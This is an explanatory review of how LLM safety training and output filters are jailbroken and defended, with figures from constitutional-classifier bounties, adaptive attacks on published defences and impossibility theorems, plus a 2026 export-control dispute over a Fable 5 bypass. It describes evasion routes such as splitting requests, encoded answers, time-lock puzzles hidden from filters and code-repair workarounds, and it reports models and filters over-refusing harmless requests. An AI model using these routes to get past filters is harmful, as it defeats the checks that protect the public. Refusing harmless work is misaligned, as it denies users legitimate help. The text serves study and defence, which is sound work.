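The reinforcement learning is unusually simple because the developers know whether each training conversation came from a harmful or a harmless request. In one version, the model gets a reward of 1 if its final decision matches the type of request and an answer follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and never replying. In another version, a separate classifier judges the answer, and the model can also choose to redirect the user safely.

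The training used five kinds of multi-turn attack. The hardest test used human-written attacks, which weren't in the training. With the simple reward, the share of safe answers to these attacks rose from 38.0% to 58.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22.3% to 75.2% for Qwen3-8B. With the classifier's reward, it rose to 71.1% and 63.1% respectively. These are large improvements, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked even in the best case. The tests also replayed fixed conversations, so the attackers couldn't adjust to the new model's replies.

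The explicit decision seems essential. When the researchers removed it from the format but kept the assessment, the trained Llama model did worse on human-written attacks than the original model. Overwriting the decision could make a safe answer harmful or a harmful answer safe, although training also made the answer itself somewhat more resistant. A wrong decision is therefore a serious failure, and this method doesn't train the model to recover from one.

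### More refusals and lost ability

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on most of these tests, so a fair comparison also needs harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that each model refused. The two rows for Llama-3-8B are based on a different mix of prompts from the other rows.

| Method and model | Comparison | Comparison refused | Method refused |
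|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, Gemma-2-9B | Original model | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Recovery training, Llama-3-8B | Plain refusal training | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Recovery with random removal, Llama-3-8B | Plain refusal training | 39.5% | 29.0% |
| Curriculum training, Yi-1.5-9B | Ordinary DPO | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| ShallowDefend, simple reward, Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, simple reward, Qwen3-8B | Original model | 7.2% | 26.4% |

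ShallowDefend caused the clearest increase in unnecessary refusals, raising Qwen's refusal rate on a second set of harmless prompts from 15.6% to 56.8%. In tests by Xie and colleagues, recovery training led to fewer unnecessary refusals than plain refusal training on two models and more on the other two. They didn't test the original models, so the total increase in unnecessary refusals is unknown. Their training also included prompts from the same two collections as the test, which probably made the results look better than they would on unfamiliar prompts.

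Removing the refusal signal more often makes the trade-off worse. Raising the setting from 50% to 100% increased the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3-8B refused from 28.5% to 49.5% in one series of tests, with almost no further gain in safety.

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports that its probe flagged 0.4% of these prompts for Gemma-2-9B, while the version that prompts a new start flagged 6.2%. Neither figure includes the 14.0% of prompts that the model refused on its own.

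The models mostly lost little general ability. After recovery training, Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Curriculum training lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO. Xie's combined method lowered Llama-3-8B's mathematics score from 75.4% to 72.4% and its conversation score from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, but plain refusal training had already lowered the conversation score to 6.27.

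ShallowDefend's average score on general tests hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the training did no harm, because those tests don't use the chat format in which the new behaviour appears. In conversation, the simple reward lowered Llama's score from 6.20 to 5.86 but raised Qwen's from 6.08 to 7.36. Lyu and colleagues did not measure unnecessary refusals or general ability, which makes their low attack success rates harder to interpret.

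### Larger models and later retraining

The main training experiments all used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Kumar and colleagues ran a limited test of the effect of size, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Curriculum training reduced harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points more than ordinary DPO on the smallest model, 13 on the middle one and 29 on the largest. This trend is encouraging, but it comes from one training run per size and is weak evidence about models many times larger.

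A model's ability to stop partway through a harmful answer matters most when its weights are open, but then the user can also retrain it. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the recovery-trained Llama's refusals, though in several cases less completely than the original model's. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also damaged its refusals less than the original's.

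Recovery may be more fragile than those refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the recovery-trained Gemma refused 90% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, but only 10% of the time after 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Someone adapting the model for an innocent purpose could remove most of this protection without noticing, since the model might still refuse plain harmful requests.

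## What do filters outside the model add?

Filters can stop a harmful answer that the model would have finished. On the best-protected systems, they have helped raise the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak from minutes to hours. They also block some harmless requests, and skilled attackers still get past them.

### How a filter interrupts an answer

An input classifier reads the prompt and blocks it if its harm score passes a threshold. An output classifier reads the answer, and the most useful kind updates its score after every token, so the software can stop the answer partway through. An activation probe, such as the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*, can do the same using the model's internal activations instead of the text.

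Suppose a crafted prompt gets a model to comply with a harmful request. A filter scores the answer for harm as the model writes it, and the software stops any answer that scores above 0.5. The score might be 0.05 during a general introduction, 0.30 when the answer names a dangerous material, and 0.70 when it starts to explain how to make the material, so the software stops the answer there. Without the filter, the model would probably have continued, because harmful text makes more harmful text likely. The same text raises the filter's score, because developers trained the filter to label text rather than continue it.

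When a filter stops an answer partway through, the user keeps the text that has already appeared, so any delay in stopping gives them more of the answer. In an early test of Anthropic's filters, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's report appeared to show a complete bypass of the filters until the company found the error.

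Providers can also restrict what callers may send, as Anthropic does by blocking prefilling on its newest models. Unlike a classifier, this rule applies whether or not the text looks harmful, so disguising the text doesn't get around it. But it also blocks legitimate uses of prefilling, and it can't stop a prompt that gets the model to write a compliant opening itself. A filter on the answer can still catch what follows that opening.

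### Training a filter from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Developers then build the training data in four steps:

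1. A model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreak methods.
3. A language model generates further attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
4. Developers add many ordinary requests and answers, to reduce false alarms.

To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new data.

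The output classifier has to score unfinished answers, but each training label describes a complete one. Sharma and colleagues first train the score at every token to match that label. They then gradually switch to training the highest score so far, because in use a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Starting with the highest score alone could make training unstable, since only one token in each answer would affect the weights.

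### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject. The testers knew how the system was built and tried to get it to answer ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

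None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. When answers needed detail similar to the unprotected model's, no report covered more than five questions, and the most successful tester covered six across several reports. Some of these successes were probably of little use to an attacker. Testers often reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got an answer that scored points because it was so long.

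Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a usable answer for each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation as an illustration. It probably overstates the protection, since a real attacker could fill the gaps from books or other AI models.

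The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product. An improved version used filters built from a smaller model and a longer list of permitted content. On automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

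The best-known results therefore come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the impractical one, while the practical one was tested on a prepared set of attacks. Some of those attacks used methods left out of the filters' training, so the result shows that the filters can generalize to some extent, but nobody in this test adjusted the attacks to get past the new filters.

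Anthropic also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts to measure how much each layer helped. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with safety training and an input classifier, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers. The rate was probably low even without safety training because testers had heavily reworded their questions.

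### When each part looks harmless

An attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless to an input classifier, or get the model to word its answer so that it seems harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that both methods could get past Anthropic's 2025 design. Two such attacks also left the attacker with a less capable model, lowering Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This loss may shrink as models improve, since Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less accuracy under jailbreaks.

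The successor design uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request as the model writes. Pieces of a request often become recognisable once the model starts to combine them, and a strangely worded answer is easier to interpret alongside the question.

An exchange classifier still can't detect a harmful project if an attacker splits it across separate conversations. OpenAI reports that it improved how its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra handle context across conversations.

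### Making the checks cheaper

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first filter can raise many false alarms because each one leads only to a second check.

If running the accurate filter on all traffic costs 1, a cascade costs roughly

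c + e

where c is the cost of the cheap filter and e is the share of traffic it passes on. In the first cascade, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the accurate one and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43.

The final design replaces the low-compute filter with a linear probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter filter. With c close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055, which is the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

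The probe also has to learn from labels that cover a whole exchange, including any harmless opening. Its training averages the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm. It then weights the loss at each position in proportion to exp(z̄ / τ), where z̄ is the averaged logit and τ is set to 1. A position with an averaged logit of 4 therefore counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. A low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the answer later turns harmful, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

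For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the text classifier's at 0.45. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, this kind of combination worked better than pairing two text classifiers, apparently because the probe and the text classifier made different mistakes.

Paid testers attacked all four designs, this time with eight target questions. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

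| Design | Serious breaks | Test queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one serious break in 198,000 queries, which is not strong evidence of progress. At the first design's rate, that many queries would have produced 3.7 breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. This is better evidence that they are stronger as a group, but the rewards, the questions and the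 models behind the filters also changed between tests.

The paper compares the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, its own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the final design reduced refusals on comparable traffic by about a third. The reduction in compute was much larger.

Paid testing also missed some attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, but needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The automated search that Zhu and colleagues tested also got past a classifier that Anthropic had deployed.

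### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests if attacks are rare. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 attacks. Its filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It therefore blocks 99 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests, and the share of blocked requests that are attacks is

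99 / (99 + 10,000) = 0.0098

or about 1%. Halving the false-positive rate would spare 5,000 harmless requests, but attacks would still make up only about 2% of those blocked. Detecting the last attack as well would hardly change the share. A provider that suspended every account after one block would therefore suspend mostly innocent users.

False alarms affect some users more than others. If all 10,000 came from 100,000 harmless requests about biology, the filter would block one in ten of biologists' requests, while most other users would never notice it. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, refusals increased more for questions about chemistry. The probe in the later study also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

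Giving the user a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal can reduce the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's filters flag a query, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some with only harmless requests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Switching models also limits what an attacker gains. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the filters kept sending queries to Opus 4.8. Legitimate security researchers face the same limit unless they qualify for the version with fewer safeguards.

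A provider can also apply stricter rules only where attacks are more common. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose flagged accounts send 100,000 of the 10 million harmless requests but 80 of the 100 attacks. A strict filter used only on those accounts, with a 1% false-positive rate, would block 1,000 harmless requests and about 79 attacks. Attacks would then make up about 7% of blocked requests. Only the ordinary rules would apply to the other 20 attacks.

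### Why tests on known attacks overstate security

People wrote the attacks in a fixed list of jailbreaks before they had seen the defence under test, and developers may have trained the defence on similar examples. Real attackers can study the defence's responses and change their approach. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a classifier added to Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new technique.

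Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much this matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The methods used the model's gradients, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model. Each repeatedly generated attacks, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

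Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. The table shows some of the results. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the team used different tests for different defences.

| Defence | How it works | Main threat | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's instructions after untrusted text | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful examples | Jailbreaks | 100% |
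| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a hidden task and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

MetaSecAlign reported that attacks from a fixed set succeeded 2% of the time. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about its hidden task, but an attack designed without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time.

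On a selected group of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence can therefore withstand an automated search and still fail against people. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the program, because a case counted as a human success if any one of several hundred people succeeded.

These results don't show that Anthropic's classifiers would fail over 90% of the time. Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers aimed at prompt injection. The automated search also had access to each detector's confidence score, which public services usually don't reveal. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They still recommend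 detectors as one layer of protection, since these can stop less sophisticated attacks.

### How much expert time does a jailbreak take?

A defence that an expert can eventually break may still deter people with less skill or time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, therefore measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system they have tested.

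The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Bypassing the earlier system's safeguards took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked. Bypassing the later system's took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

This is evidence of progress, but the comparison covers only two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found much less improvement for some developers and for other kinds of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models also can't repair copies that people have already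 downloaded.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that performance on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² of 0.097). It attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that its filter can't.

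The hours experts need to find an attack show how difficult the search is. But if an expert publishes a universal jailbreak, someone with no special skill may be able to copy it until the provider blocks it. Fast detection and repair therefore matter as much as a long search time, and they are possible only while the provider still controls the model.

### Results for newer models

Developers' own tests of their 2026 models show large improvements. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to perform offensive cybersecurity tasks in 5.4% of attempts, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and retry when blocked, which made the test harder than a fixed list of attacks. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says it hadn't seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. A public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts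 and an estimated 1,000 hours of work found no universal jailbreak, but found two that worked for particular tasks.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cybersecurity, so the filters still block some harmless work. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

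The underlying model improved less consistently. When Anthropic tested it without Fable's extra safeguards, it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it couldn't check. Filters can compensate for this in the subjects they cover, mainly biology and cybersecurity, but they probably do little for subjects such as psychological manipulation, where Franco's attacks on Fable 5.1 often succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version, with one underlying model and added cybersecurity and biology safeguards for general users.

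OpenAI also combines trained refusals with filters, and with GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for this gain, so it isn't evidence that the filters improved. OpenAI says Astra also refused fewer harmless requests, so it's unlikely that the model just became more cautious overall. OpenAI tested Astra against both jailbreaks from earlier testing and new automated attacks, but the 91.5% figure alone doesn't show how long the model would withstand a person who kept adapting their attacks.

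## Can guardrails be made unbreakable?

Guardrails probably can't be made unbreakable, at least in a general-purpose model that stays useful, although nobody has proved this. Existing theorems show that certain guardrails must fail under certain conditions, but real systems meet those conditions only in part. Developers therefore try to make jailbreaks hard to find and to limit what they unlock. How much protection is enough became a political question in June 2026, when the US government treated one reported jailbreak as a reason to restrict two leading models.

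### How a prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if safety training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it out. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The component P₋ behaves badly, and the component P₊ behaves well. The weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. A prompt shifts the shares much as evidence shifts a belief. Text that is more likely under P₋ than under P₊ raises the share of P₋, which makes the model more likely to continue as P₋ would.

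In an invented example, the odds of the bad component start at one in a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the odds are 13.8 nats (units of natural logarithm) from even. If each token of a crafted prompt shifts them by 0.1 nats, which multiplies them by about 1.105, the attacker needs

13.8 / 0.1 = 138

tokens to reach even odds. Another 46 tokens would raise the bad component's share to 99%. The table shows the number of tokens needed to reach even odds from other starting points.

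| Starting odds | 0.1 nats per token | 0.01 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | 691 |
| 1 in 1 million | 138 | 1,382 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 207 | 2,072 |

If each prompt token shifts the model 0.1 nats towards a behaviour, an attacker needs only 69 more tokens to elicit that behaviour after it has been made a thousand times rarer. The attacker needs far more extra tokens if each token is made a tenth as effective.

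The theorem follows the same logic but counts sentences. It scores each sentence from −1 (bad) to 1 (good) and makes two assumptions about P₋. Its average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. And each sentence it writes favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is. There is then a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. The proof builds this prompt by sampling text from P₋.

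Several common defences only make the required prompt longer. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds log(n)/β sentences to the prompt. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. In a gradual attack, however, the model's earlier replies are cooperative and help the attacker, which is consistent with Cisco's evidence that extra turns often help attackers.

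### Do real models fit the theorem?

Any distribution can be split into a better-behaved part and a worse-behaved part, so the mixture by itself is a very weak assumption. The assumptions about P₋, the worse-behaved part, are much stronger. A softmax gives every token some probability, so every harmful answer has some chance of appearing, but this alone doesn't mean a prompt can make it likely.

A model that can recover from harmful text may not meet the theorem's assumptions. Suppose that after any harmful sentence, whatever came before it, a model has at least a 10% chance of stopping. The probability of n further harmful sentences is then at most 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one in a million after 132 sentences. A component that always wrote harmful text would therefore need a share below one in a million, and this limit would approach zero for longer texts. The theorem's guarantee no longer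 applies to such a component. This offers little protection in practice, since the model could still write ten harmful sentences in a row up to 35% of the time.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2 13B Chat. Nobody knows how to extract a model's real components, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the bad behaviour and used it as a stand-in for P₋. For two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, they estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence and log(1/α) at 18 to 30 nats, which means starting odds between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. In one test, the fitted values predicted that about three sentences would change the chat model's behaviour, and it did change at around that length. A default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

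These results support the proposed mechanism, but eliciting attitudes is a mild test. They don't show that three sentences would extract accurate instructions for a weapon. The estimated β was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base version. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out, which would offset some of the benefit.

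They suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. But in the invented example, a 1,000-token prompt shifts the odds by 100 nats, so the odds would have to start below about one in 10⁴³ to stay below even. Many ordinary uses need much longer prompts.

A filter seems a more practical response, because the theorem covers only the model. The prompts in its proof consist of openly bad text, which a separate classifier might easily recognise. Other theorems address whether filters can make up for the model's weakness.

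### When a filter can't know what the reader will decode

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments against relying on filters. None of them depends on the filter being less capable than the model.

One argument against unbreakable guardrails uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter therefore can't correctly judge all the code a model might write. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A filter could also block any program it couldn't verify, though this would block many harmless ones too.

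Another argument, about encoded answers, does apply to text of limited length. Suppose a filter permits some outputs and blocks others. Any permitted text can be turned into a blocked one by some possible code. If the filter must block everything its reader could decode into something harmful, and the reader might have any code, it must block the permitted text too, so it has to allow everything or nothing.

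The proof allows any code, including one in which a birthday greeting stands for instructions to make a bomb. But anyone able to write that code would already have the instructions. A real attacker needs a general rule, such as a cipher, that can encode text the attacker hasn't seen. The model usually learns the rule from the prompt, where an exchange classifier can read it too. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that see both input and output, and they didn't study filters that read the model's internal state. They expect such filters to have problems too, since working out what a complicated instruction does may require running it.

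Their last argument is that a user can combine harmless answers from separate conversations. Even a filter that permits only two outputs would eventually leak a whole forbidden answer, because the attacker can have the model use those outputs to reveal it one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each would take 8,000 requests, which a provider could notice. Combining more useful pieces is faster, but the attacker has to know how they fit together. For example, someone who doesn't already know a recipe can't reconstruct it from a list of its letters.

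### Hiding a request behind a slow puzzle

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that an attacker could in principle exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. Solving the standard version requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that nobody can speed this up much without knowing the primes, even with many computers working in parallel.

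In the construction, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits. The attacker then feeds the puzzle to a program that writes harmless prompts and normally uses random digits to choose its words. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless one. A specially built model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. If solving the puzzle takes ten seconds and the filter has one second per prompt, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

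The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, since providers want filters that use little compute. The theorem's weakness is that it proves only that some model defeats every fast prompt filter, not that every model does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't look for a puzzle in the pattern of someone's words unless a prompt told it to, and a filter could read that instruction.

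They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which seemed artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They also prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with attackers through a secret or public key. In that case, no efficient prompt filter can detect the hidden requests, even one with more computing power than the model. This matters most if a provider doesn't trust the model, for example because someone may have tampered with its training.

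Another of their theorems covers filters that check a model's answers. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This also holds for filters that run longer than the model. However, Ball and colleagues chose the definition of harm to make the proof work. They note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, as it often is with instructions for a known weapon. The result is more relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

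Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that no method of building such filters works for every possible model. The main theorem also doesn't cover activation probes, because they read calculations the model has already done. If a model solved a puzzle that hid a harmful request, a probe might detect the request without solving the puzzle.

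### Raising the cost and removing the knowledge

None of these theorems establishes how much effort a successful attack would take. Glukhov and colleagues propose treating misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users, because security engineers often manage risks they can't eliminate.

The measured cost of bypassing guardrails differs widely between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks tested. That result doesn't prove that either model is unbreakable, but the difference in cost matters to an attacker with limited money.

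Newer models still fail occasionally. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. Even at rates this low, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed.

Removing a dangerous ability completely would avoid Wolf's theorem, because α would be zero. A developer might try to do this by leaving the relevant material out of the training data or by training the model to forget it. A model that didn't know a recipe couldn't recite it under any persona. But an attacker could supply missing facts in the prompt, and a capable model might work out others from general science.

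Removing an ability from a model is even harder when attackers and defenders both need it. A model that can't find security flaws in software can't repair unknown ones either. The dispute of June 2026 was about this overlap.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

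According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share its report. PBS says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

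According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Taken strictly, this reasoning calls for guardrails that nobody can circumvent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) responds that no provider can currently offer perfect resistance, and that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic said it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to use monitoring to catch the ones that worked. It also kept customer data for 30 days to study those jailbreaks.

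On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### How serious was the bypass?

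The administration treated it as a national security risk. David Sacks, formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak (Fortune, 2026). Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that a senior official called the controls a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate.

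Anthropic called the bypass narrow. On the day of the order, it said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report with officials and Amazon, it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Three of the other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

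Anthropic made these comparisons itself, and it had a strong commercial reason to call the bypass minor. The comparisons do address the right question, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the update and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, went further and denied that it was a bypass. Anthropic had privately shown her the research and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.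 Moussouris regards this as ordinary defensive work and one of the most valuable uses of such a model.

The same output could still help an attacker. In *Fix this code*, Kahn (2026) points out that the model had to find the flaws before it could fix them, so someone could use the repairs to locate vulnerabilities. Kahn adds that the technique didn't give access to Mythos's most powerful ability, finding several flaws and combining them into an attack on its own. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do similar reviews.

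Moussouris also wrote that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time, which seems to contradict the first claim, but it also interrupts ordinary coding more often, which supports the second.

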